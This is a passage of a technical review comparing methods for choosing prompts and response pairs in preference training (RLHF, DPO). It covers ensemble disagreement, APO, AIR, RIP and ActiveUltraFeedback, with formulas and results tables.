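The same check also works for whole prompts. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the offsets that can distort Afrin and Shihab's measure. In the earlier example, where one model gives scores of 1 and 5 and another gives 5 and 9, this leaves no disagreement. The resulting measure equals, up to a constant factor, the average variance of the score differences over all pairs of responses.

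Banerjee and colleagues describe their ten reward models as independently trained, but the models share every layer except the last, called the head, and learn from the same pairs. With the shared layers frozen, fitting a head under the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex problem, so different heads can't get stuck in separate local optima. If trained to convergence, the heads would agree wherever the data determine the answer. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for half an epoch, so some of the disagreement probably reflects different starting weights and unfinished training, and that part is a poor guide to where labels are needed.

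They also modify PPO to hold the policy closer to its starting point on responses where the heads disagree. With GPT-2 and the ten heads, 5 percent of 80 trained policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29 percent under ordinary PPO, and average reward was statistically indistinguishable between the two methods. High disagreement is thus a reason to label a prompt and to avoid optimizing hard on it until it has been labeled.

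### Early results

Using disagreement among reward models to choose what people should compare is an older idea than language-model assistants, and its early results were mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips. They chose the clips on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models varied most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it performed worse than random choice on some tasks.

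Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language reward models, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. They used the ensembles described earlier, in which every member starts from the same pretrained model. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, and they attributed this partly to the members being too similar.

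### A case where random prompts fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and a budget of $T$ labels that is much smaller than $N$. The reward is linear in two features with true weights $\theta^*$, and $a$ is the better response to every prompt:

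- **Ordinary prompts:** for $N-1$ of them, the feature difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$.
- **The odd prompt:** for the one remaining, it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$.
- **True weights:** $\theta^* = \alpha\,(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which makes the true reward gap $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

With a small budget, random sampling will probably miss the odd prompt. Setting $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ makes the gap so large that raters will probably choose $a$ every time. The best-fitting weights of the allowed size are then $(\alpha, 0)$, because the ordinary prompts give no information about the second feature. These weights rank the responses correctly on every ordinary prompt, but they predict a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the odd prompt and so favor the worse response. This happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels,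 that is 98 percent, and the reward lost on the odd prompt is about 9.2.

Selecting by reward spread wouldn't single out the odd prompt here, even with a perfect reward model, because every prompt has the same true gap. Looking for predictions near one half would also miss it, because the fitted model's prediction $p$ for that prompt is wrong but very close to 0 or 1, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001.

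Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method that Das and colleagues propose, does find it. APO keeps a matrix that records which feature directions past labels have covered,

$$H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \dot\sigma(z_s^\top \hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $z_s$ is the feature difference of the pair labelled at step $s$, $\hat\theta_t$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\dot\sigma$ is the slope of the sigmoid (the same $p(1-p)$ as before), and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Each step then runs as follows:

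1. For every pair of responses to every prompt, compute $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}$. This is large when $z$ points in a direction that past labels have hardly covered.
2. For each prompt, take the pair with the largest value.
3. Buy a label for the prompt whose pair has the largest value overall, and refit the weights.

The quantity in step 1 is proportional to the standard error of the predicted gap. It serves the same purpose as ensemble disagreement about a score difference, but requires only one model and a formula. In the constructed case, APO would choose the odd prompt for its first or second label. Das and colleagues prove that APO's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

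Das and colleagues measure the failure of random sampling by the reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool, and their result depends heavily on that choice. If all 10,000 prompts are equally common in use, one bad answer lowers the average reward by about 0.0009. The result matters most when a rare kind of prompt is also important, such as a medical emergency, and has little bearing on average benchmark scores. They do report gains over random sampling in practice, with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a modified version of APO that collects labels in batches.

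### Uncertain gaps and uncertain orders

A rule like APO's can use labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make this objection to methods that select pairs only by the width of a confidence interval. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval is four times as wide, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the developer already knows which response is better. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better.

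Zhao and Jun instead divide the uncertainty by the size of the gap. Their ideal way to spread labels over the pairs, with $\lambda_z$ now the share that goes to pair $z$, is the one that minimizes

$$\max_z \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}, \qquad H_\lambda = \sum_{z'} \lambda_{z'}\,\dot\sigma(z'^\top\theta^*)\,z'z'^\top.$$

In the example, the ratio of the margin of error to the gap is 0.67 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. The true weights $\theta^*$ are unknown, so a practical algorithm must estimate them as labels come in. The paper gives one such algorithm with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs, and a simpler one that greedily picks the next pair. It reports better results than those of existing methods on real and synthetic preference data, including in reward model accuracy and picking the best of several responses.

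Their objective is to order every pair correctly, and the number of labels needed to settle a pair grows roughly with $1/\text{gap}^2$. A gap of 0.2 can therefore take about a hundred times as many labels as a gap of 2, and an exact tie can never be settled, though their theory assumes there are none. The objective also counts a mistake on a near tie the same as a mistake on a large gap, even though it harms the user far less. Zhao and Jun point out that Das and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every response below the best one.

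### Whether disagreement finds mistakes

Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and error, but a newer test was more encouraging. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models, each on a separate set of UltraFeedback prompts and from different starting weights. A language model supplied the labels for training and testing. On 37,614 comparisons from new prompts, the ensemble's average prediction matched the label 92.0 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least, and 59.4 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most.

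Disagreement is still an imprecise way to find errors. A randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The tenth of predictions with the most disagreement contains only about a sixth of all the errors. Some of those errors may be near ties, because predicted probabilities vary most between models when they are close to one half.

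Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to produce comparisons that cause disagreement within the ensemble. One model writes a response meant to keep disagreement low, and the other sees it and writes an alternative meant to raise disagreement. They flagged any comparison with more disagreement than 90 percent of the untrained models' comparisons. Of the trained pair's comparisons, 9.6 percent were both flagged and wrongly ranked by the ensemble, compared with 4.4 percent of the untrained pair's.

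Those percentages count mistakes per generated comparison. A developer who pays for labels cares more about mistakes per label, and there the picture changes:

| Comparisons sent for labelling | Ranked wrongly by the ensemble, % |
|---|---|
| Trained pair, unselected | 19.4 |
| Trained pair, flagged for disagreement | 29.7 |
| Untrained pair, unselected | 34.3 |
| Untrained pair, flagged for disagreement | about 44 |

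The last figure follows from the 4.4 percent, since about a tenth of the untrained pair's comparisons were flagged. Selecting by disagreement raised the yield for both pairs by about 10 percentage points. But labelling random comparisons from the untrained models would have exposed more mistakes than labelling the flagged ones from the trained pair. Formenti and colleagues also didn't retrain the ensemble on the mistakes they found, so the experiment doesn't show that such labels produce a better reward model.

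### Mistakes that all the models share

Reward models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and then they won't disagree about them. Afrin and Shihab treat each model's score as the true quality of the response, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error, and prove that shared errors can't be detected from the scores alone. For example, if every model gives long answers one point too many, the scores are the same as they would be if the models were right and people valued long answers one point more. Finding the shared error therefore takes outside evidence, such as human labels.

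Low disagreement can therefore go with large errors. If each model's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$, Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

If five models' errors each have a variance of 1.25, of which 1 is shared and 0.25 is independent, the expected disagreement is 0.2 and the variance of the average error is 1.05. If all of the variance is independent, the expected disagreement rises to 1.0, but the variance of the average error falls to 0.25. Disagreement reflects the independent part of the error, which averaging the models would largely remove anyway.

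Reward models seem to share much of their error in practice. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models from three model families and found that averaging them reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes. The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share. In another check, two reward models that they held out as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which shows how misleading such a reference can be.

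Formenti and colleagues trained their reward models on separate data, which should make the models' errors more independent. Their results look better than Gleave and Irving's, but the two projects differ in too many ways to credit the data split alone. One language model also labelled all the training data and decided what counted as a mistake in the test, so all five models would share any bias in its judgments, and the results would not reveal it. A developer who buys labels only where models disagree would miss such biases too, which is a good reason to spend part of the budget on random prompts.

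### A small trial against random selection

Afrin and Shihab ran one direct test of choosing prompts for policy training by disagreement. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they ran three rounds of DPO on high-disagreement prompts and, separately, on the same number of random prompts. They scored the results on 120 prompts with a reward model not used in training. Across three random seeds, the policy trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 (95 percent confidence interval −0.023 to 0.069).

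The trial, with only three seeds, was too small to be conclusive. All three differences were positive, which gave a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the lowest the exact test can produce with three seeds. Getting below 0.05 would take at least six seeds, with every difference in the same direction. They conclude that the trial neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one.

They also planned a comparison with prompts matched on initial reward, but did not run it. That control matters because reward models may disagree most on hard prompts, where the policy's responses score poorly. If hard prompts train better for some other reason, selection by disagreement would appear to work even though disagreement contributed nothing. They have also not yet run the planned controls for response length and the size of the training updates.

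Even a larger version of this trial wouldn't test the argument for buying labels. The ensemble's average score decided which response was preferred, so training added no new information about human preferences, and the reward models never changed. The trial therefore couldn't provide the main expected benefit of high-disagreement prompts, a better reward model. It still had their main drawback, unreliable labels, because the ensemble's average is most likely to be wrong on these prompts if the results of Formenti and colleagues carry over.

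## Whether choosing prompts or choosing response pairs gains more

Several of these experiments changed the prompts and the response pairs at the same time. When each prompt's best response is paired with its worst, keeping the half of the prompts with the widest reward gaps gives the same training set as keeping the half of the pairs with the widest margins, so an improvement in the model doesn't show which choice helped. The distinction matters to developers because selecting prompts means discarding some of them, whereas better pairs can be chosen for every prompt in the pool.

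### A two-by-two comparison

Separating the two effects takes four training runs with the same number of labelled pairs. Call their benchmark scores $S_{00}$ to $S_{11}$:

| | Random pair from each prompt | Selected pair from each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | $S_{00}$ | $S_{01}$ |
| Selected prompts | $S_{10}$ | $S_{11}$ |

The average gain from choosing prompts is then

$$\tfrac12\big[(S_{10}-S_{00})+(S_{11}-S_{01})\big],$$

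and the average gain from choosing pairs is the same expression with $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ exchanged. All four runs are necessary because the gains may overlap. Suppose the scores are 30 with neither choice, 32 with either one alone, and 33 with both. A study that adds the choices one after the other would credit 2 points to whichever came first and 1 point to the other.

Random pairing doesn't separate the effects completely, because prompts with a wide spread still supply pairs with larger margins on average. If five responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, two random ones differ by 2 points on average. If they score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, the average difference is 1. A stricter test would use pairs with the same margin from both prompts, say 2 points, and check whether the prompt with the wider spread still trains a better model. This wouldn't work for a margin of 4, which only the first prompt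 can supply. Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid the problem, since every untied pair has a margin of 1 whether the policy succeeds in one of eight attempts or in four.

It would also help to measure the spread on one set of responses and form the pairs from another. Otherwise, a single reward model error can both get a prompt selected and determine its chosen or rejected response. Guo and colleagues used separate sets in their run on the top tenth of UltraFeedback, but had no run on a random tenth for comparison. Ye and colleagues' runs without rewriting changed the prompts but always paired the best response with the worst.

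### Adding one rule at a time

*AIR* tested both kinds of choice by adding rules in sequence, with 14,000 training pairs at every step. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.03 | – |
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| Each response scored on its own, not beside another | 42.15 | +1.78 |
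| Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 points | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| Pairs whose chosen response scores at least 8 | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| Pairs that mix the starting model's responses with other models' | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Prompts with low score variance | 45.68 | +1.07 |

The three pair rules added 2.46 points together, and the prompt rule added 1.07. That compares three rules with one, however. The average pair rule added 0.82 points, so the prompt rule did slightly better than a typical pair rule and worse than the best one. (The text of *AIR* gives 1.6 points for the rule about high scores, but the scores in its table differ by 1.36.)

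The order of the rules may have affected these shares. Before the prompt rule was applied, the pair rules had already removed pairs with wide margins and pairs with poor chosen responses, both of which are more common on high-variance prompts. If the rules overlap, applying the prompt rule first would have produced a larger gain from it. The gain could also have been smaller, if low-variance prompts help only once the pairs are good. A run with the prompt rule alone would settle this, but *AIR* reports none with the same 14,000 pairs.

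Two of the pair rules also select prompts. Requiring the chosen response to score 8 drops any prompt with no such response, and requiring a margin of 2 drops any prompt whose responses all score within a point of each other. Some of the 1.81 points credited to those two rules may therefore come from dropping hard, confusing or very easy prompts.

### Which pairs helped in AIR

In separate tests, *AIR* changed one property of the pairs at a time. Avoiding very wide margins mattered far more than avoiding narrow ones. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a margin of 4 or more by 5.42 points on average, and beat pairs with a margin of 1 by 1.29 points. On Arena-Hard, the leads were 11.8 and 0.2 points.

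That result looks much larger than the 0.45 points that the margin rule added in the sequence because the separate test compares the best group with the worst, while the sequence compares the best group with an ordinary mixture. Margins of 0 and 1 are the most common in the data and larger ones are steadily rarer, so an ordinary mixture contains few of the pairs that did the most harm.

The quality of the responses made an even bigger difference. With the distribution of margins held fixed, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. A comparison between two good answers was therefore more useful than one between two poor answers with the same margin. This again partly reflects the prompts, since some are much easier to answer well.

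The source of the responses mattered too. Pairing one response from the starting model with one from another model beat using only other models' responses by 1.38 points, and beat using only the starting model's own by 2.56. *AIR* then kept the mixture at half and half but made every chosen response come from one source and every rejected response from the other:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average of three benchmarks |
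|---|---|---|
| Either source | Either source | 29.39 |
| Starting model | Another model | 23.37 |
| Another model | Starting model | 15.88 |

The starting model averages 16.87 on those benchmarks, so training with the last rule left the model slightly worse than no preference training would have. *AIR* suggests that when the source always predicts the label, the policy learns to recognize the source instead of learning what makes an answer good. A bad choice of pairs can evidently cancel the whole benefit of training. A poor choice of prompts did less damage. Llama still improved clearly when Guo and colleagues trained it on the half of the prompts with the lowest preference variance.

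### Changing the pairing rule in RIP

Yu and colleagues asked whether a different pairing rule could replace their prompt filter. Rejecting a response scored above the lowest narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards and raises the rejected reward, without removing any prompts. They always chose the highest-scored of 64 responses and varied which one they rejected. The margins in the table are what would be expected if the scores followed a normal distribution.

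| Rejected response | Expected margin, standard deviations | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 4.7 | 0.1830 |
| 25th percentile | 3.0 | 0.1842 |
| Median | 2.3 | 0.1839 |
| 75th percentile | 1.7 | 0.1821 |
| Random | 2.4 | 0.1835 |
| Lowest-scored, after the RIP prompt filter | – | 0.1898 |

Moderate margins did best, as in *AIR*, but the best pairing rule beat best-versus-worst pairing by only 0.0012, while the prompt filter beat it by 0.0068. Yu and colleagues conclude that a wide gap or a poor rejected response is more a sign of a bad prompt than of a bad pair.

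The benchmark results support this less clearly. Using the 25th-percentile response left the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate almost unchanged, at 48.2 against 48.4, so the gain there seems to depend entirely on filtering. But the same change raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. The prompt filter reached 43.1 and 45.6, so the pairing rule alone produced more than half of the filter's gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three quarters of it on WildBench, while keeping all 20,000 prompts.

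They also combined the pairing rules with single prompt filters, which comes close to the two-by-two design:

| Prompts | Best against worst | Best against 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1830 | 0.1842 |
| Those with narrow gaps | 0.1854 | 0.1860 |
| Those with high rejected rewards | 0.1880 | 0.1868 |

The gap filter added 0.0021 on average across the two pairing rules. The new pairing rule added 0.0012 without the gap filter and 0.0006 with it, an average of 0.0009, so the two gains overlapped a little. The pairing rule lowered the score when combined with the filter on rejected rewards, and its average effect with and without that filter was zero.

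Choosing prompts mattered more than choosing pairs in this comparison, but the comparison isn't quite fair to either. The filtered runs used fewer prompts, which probably puts the filters at a disadvantage, because a random half of the prompts did slightly worse than the full set. The filters also measure the rejected response of the pair actually used, so the two columns don't contain exactly the same filtered prompts. The results are again from single runs judged by ArmoRM, so a pairing effect of 0.0012 could easily be noise. The comparison is also a weak test of how much pairing can help, because every rule kept the same chosen response.

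The same appendix shows what extra samples are good for:

| Responses per prompt | Without the prompt filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1821 | 0.1860 |
| 16 | 0.1827 | 0.1878 |
| 32 | 0.1829 | 0.1882 |
| 64 | 0.1831 | 0.1898 |

Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 8 raises the reward of the best response and lowers that of the worst, but it barely improved the model trained without the filter. With the filter, the improvement was almost four times as large. Yu and colleagues suggest that more samples make their measures of a prompt more accurate. Filtering with 8 responses per prompt also beat not filtering with 64, while generating an eighth as many responses.

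### Choosing pairs while the prompts stay fixed

A much larger effect of pairing appears in the work of Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used every prompt in UltraFeedback and changed only which two responses to compare. For each batch of prompts, their method runs as follows:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
2. A small ensemble of reward models predicts a score $r$ for each response and an uncertainty $s$, the standard deviation across the ensemble.
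3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses.
4. A language model acting as judge scores the two, which decides the chosen and the rejected response.
5. The ensemble trains on all the comparisons so far, and the next batch begins.

The rules use different criteria to choose response pairs. If $g$ is the predicted gap between two responses and $u$ is a multiple of their summed uncertainties, the most optimistic probability that the first is better is $\sigma(g+u)$ and the most pessimistic is $\sigma(g-u)$. InfoMax, an existing rule, picks the pair with the largest difference between these probabilities. DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the pair with the highest optimistic probability. With $u = 1$, the difference is 0.46 for a predicted tie and 0.10 for a predicted gap of 3, so InfoMax picks the tie. The optimistic probabilities are 0.73 and 0.98, so DeltaUCB picks the wide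 gap. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), uses the ensemble's uncertainty to draw two sets of random scores, then pairs the highest-scoring response in one set with the lowest-scoring response in the other.

Melikidze and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on each dataset and averaged its gains on school maths, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2.

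| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Policy's average gain, points | Reward model's gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses against another of the four | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two responses likely to be best) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
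| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With the same prompts and the same number of judged responses, DRTS beat random pairing by 8.1 points. This is well above the 0.8 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as the minimum significant difference for the trained policies. (By that standard, two of the three pair steps in *AIR* would not be significant, although the benchmarks differ.) Over half of the 8.1 points comes from AlpacaEval, but DRTS also led on the other three benchmarks.

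The rules that select two strong responses did worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs lacked the difference in quality that training needs. InfoMax, which selects uncertain pairs, also did worse than random selection for the policy, and its small advantage for the reward model is within the noise. The theory of label information favours near ties for training a reward model, but the best reward model was trained on DeltaUCB's pairs, which have wide predicted gaps. DeltaUCB also favours uncertain responses, so a wide gap may not be enough on its own. Still, the result shows that a label's value under an idealized model is a poor guide to which dataset will work.

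These results conflict with the margin test in *AIR*, where training on very wide margins produced the worst models. Both projects started from the same Tülu 3 model, drew responses from a pool of different models and used AlpacaEval 2. One possible reason for the conflict is that DRTS and DeltaUCB keep the chosen response's quality high while making the rejected response much worse. The *AIR* test didn't hold the chosen response's score fixed, so a margin of 4 or more could come from a score of 5 against a score of 1. Another possible reason is that the projects used different judges and training settings. Melikidze and colleagues tuned their settings, while *AIR* kept one set throughout. No experiment here tests these explanations against each other.

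The benefit also doesn't depend on a large prompt pool. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 DRTS or DeltaUCB pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, even though nobody had chosen the prompts in the smaller set for their spread. This is another reason to want a comparison with a random tenth of the prompts, which Guo and colleagues' experiment lacked. Reward models needed more pairs, about 40,000, to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

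The two new rules also did well on collections of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts, and when training used IPO or SimPO instead of DPO. The fixed comparison between the two Qwen models did much worse with IPO and SimPO. Random pairs did surprisingly well with those two methods when the dataset was large, so the value of choosing pairs depends partly on the training method.

### Small margins according to the policy itself

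A different set of experiments supports choosing pairs with small margins, but measures the margin by the policy's own implicit reward. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B supervised training and one round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts. They used PairRM, a published preference model, in place of a human labeller.

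They chose data at two levels. Within a prompt, they ranked the 28 possible pairs by the policy's margin. Across the whole collection, they ranked examples, each made up of a prompt and one pair. To test one level, they chose randomly at the other. At both levels, training on the data with the smallest margins produced better models than training on randomly chosen data, and training on the data with the largest margins produced worse ones.

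Ranking across the collection doesn't isolate the effect of choosing prompts. A prompt enters the training set because one pair of its responses has a small margin, and another pair from the same prompt might not have qualified. The test does show that leaving examples out can help, since adding the 5,000 examples with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest made the model worse.

Yang and colleagues then combined prompt and response-pair selection over three rounds of iterative DPO, each using 10,000 prompts and 5,000 labels. Selecting the smallest margins at both levels improved the model in every round. With random selection at both levels, the model improved at first, but its performance later fell. The comparison tested only these two of the four possible combinations, so it can't show how much each choice contributed to the gain.

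They also tested how to spread the label budget over the rounds, using 30,000 prompts in total:

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate judged by PairRM, % | Win rate judged by GPT-4, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the budget in early rounds, because the responses for later rounds then come from a better policy. The differences between schedules are small. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 13 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the best schedule depends on which of the two judges is used.

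Muldrew and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier method that selects both prompts and response pairs, scoring prompts by entropy and pairs by certainty under the policy's implicit reward. It favours pairs with large margins, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting Muldrew's method assumes, in which the policy starts from the base model with very few labels and large margins would give larger gradients.

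The DPO gradient makes that plausible, since it weights each label by one minus the probability the policy gave to the chosen response. If the policy predicts 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, the expected weight is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a tie. If its predictions are unrelated to the labels, the expected weight is 0.5 in both cases, but the mean squared weight is 0.41 for the confident prediction and 0.25 for the tie. Large margins can therefore produce larger updates while the policy's predictions are still little better than chance, and small margins should become better as the policy learns.

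Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also keep the examples with the smallest implicit margins, but they select from datasets that are already labeled. They report that the selected 10 percent beat five other selection methods on four datasets, and beat the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons. Because they rank complete examples, they again select each prompt together with its response pair.

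Qi and colleagues use the labels to compute the margin, subtracting the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's. The pairs that rank first have the most negative margins, which means the selecting model most strongly prefers the rejected response. Some of these pairs will correct the model, and others will be labelling errors. Because the ranking requires labels, the method can't save the cost of labelling. Their gradient argument also doesn't transfer directly to a new policy, because they usually compute the margins with a different, already trained model, while the policy about to start DPO has an implicit margin of zero on every pair.

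A small implicit margin and a wide gap in true quality aren't opposites, because the average DPO update depends on how far the labeller's preference is from the policy's:

| Labeller's probability | Policy's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The most useful pairs would have a clear difference in quality that the policy hasn't learned. A rule based only on the policy's margin can't distinguish the first row from the third, and a rule based only on an external reward model can't distinguish the first from the second. This may be why Yang and colleagues favour small margins and Melikidze and colleagues favour wide ones.

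### Separate tests of contrast and difficulty

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of response pairs and the choice of prompts separately, on tasks where a program can check the answer. They generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six requirements from a list of 23, such as a fixed number of parentheses or a one-sentence summary at the end. A response's score is the share of the prompt's requirements that it meets.

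Pairs with a large difference in score generally trained better models than pairs with a small one, and a mixture of the two was often best. The difference between the responses mattered more than how many requirements they met. This disagrees with *AIR*, where a high-scoring chosen response gave the largest gain of the three pair rules. The scoring method may be the reason, since a program can reliably tell a response that meets two requirements from one that meets none, while a language model's ranking of two poor essays is probably less reliable.

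Kim and colleagues found that moderately difficult prompts led to better results across tasks than very hard ones. Hard prompts also produced fewer usable pairs, because the policy rarely wrote a response good enough to be the chosen one. But hard prompts still did worse when the dataset was kept the same size, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues define pairs by the scores each response must reach, so prompts of different difficulty can supply pairs with the same contrast. Their finding is therefore some of the better evidence that the prompt itself matters, although it concerns difficulty and not reward spread.

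### Equal labels and unequal generation

The experiments don't agree on what counts as an equal budget:

| Study | What the runs select | Labels | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIR* | Pairs, then prompts | Equal number of training pairs | Not counted |
| Yu and colleagues, pairing tests | Prompts and pairs | Fewer in filtered runs | Equal, 64 per prompt in the pool |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs, or prompts and pairs together | Equal | Not counted |
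| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs | One pair per prompt, but 0 to 30 judged responses | Estimated, but not matched |
| Qi and colleagues | Prompts and pairs together | Must exist for the whole dataset | None, because the datasets are fixed |

The same number of training pairs can require different amounts of labelling. The low-variance rule in *AIR* needs scores for several responses before it can discard a prompt, so its 14,000 final pairs required more scoring than 14,000 random ones would have. Selecting by the policy's implicit reward avoids this, because the developer can choose a pair first and then have only that pair compared. Yang and colleagues note, however, that they treat every comparison as the same amount of work, although some pairs are harder to judge.

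Selecting prompts as well as response pairs requires generating more responses per label than selecting pairs alone. Choosing the best pair from $N$ responses takes $N$ generations per label, and also keeping only a fraction $f$ of the prompts raises this to $N/f$. Yang and colleagues used $N = 8$ and $f = 1/2$ in their iterative runs, so each label required 16 responses, compared with two for random selection.

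Selecting 10,000 pairs with the method of Melikidze and colleagues requires 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. The selected set needs 50,000 fewer labels but 180,000 more responses, so it is cheaper if one label costs more than about 3.6 responses. A label from a language model may not cost that much, especially when some of the thirty models that write the responses are large.
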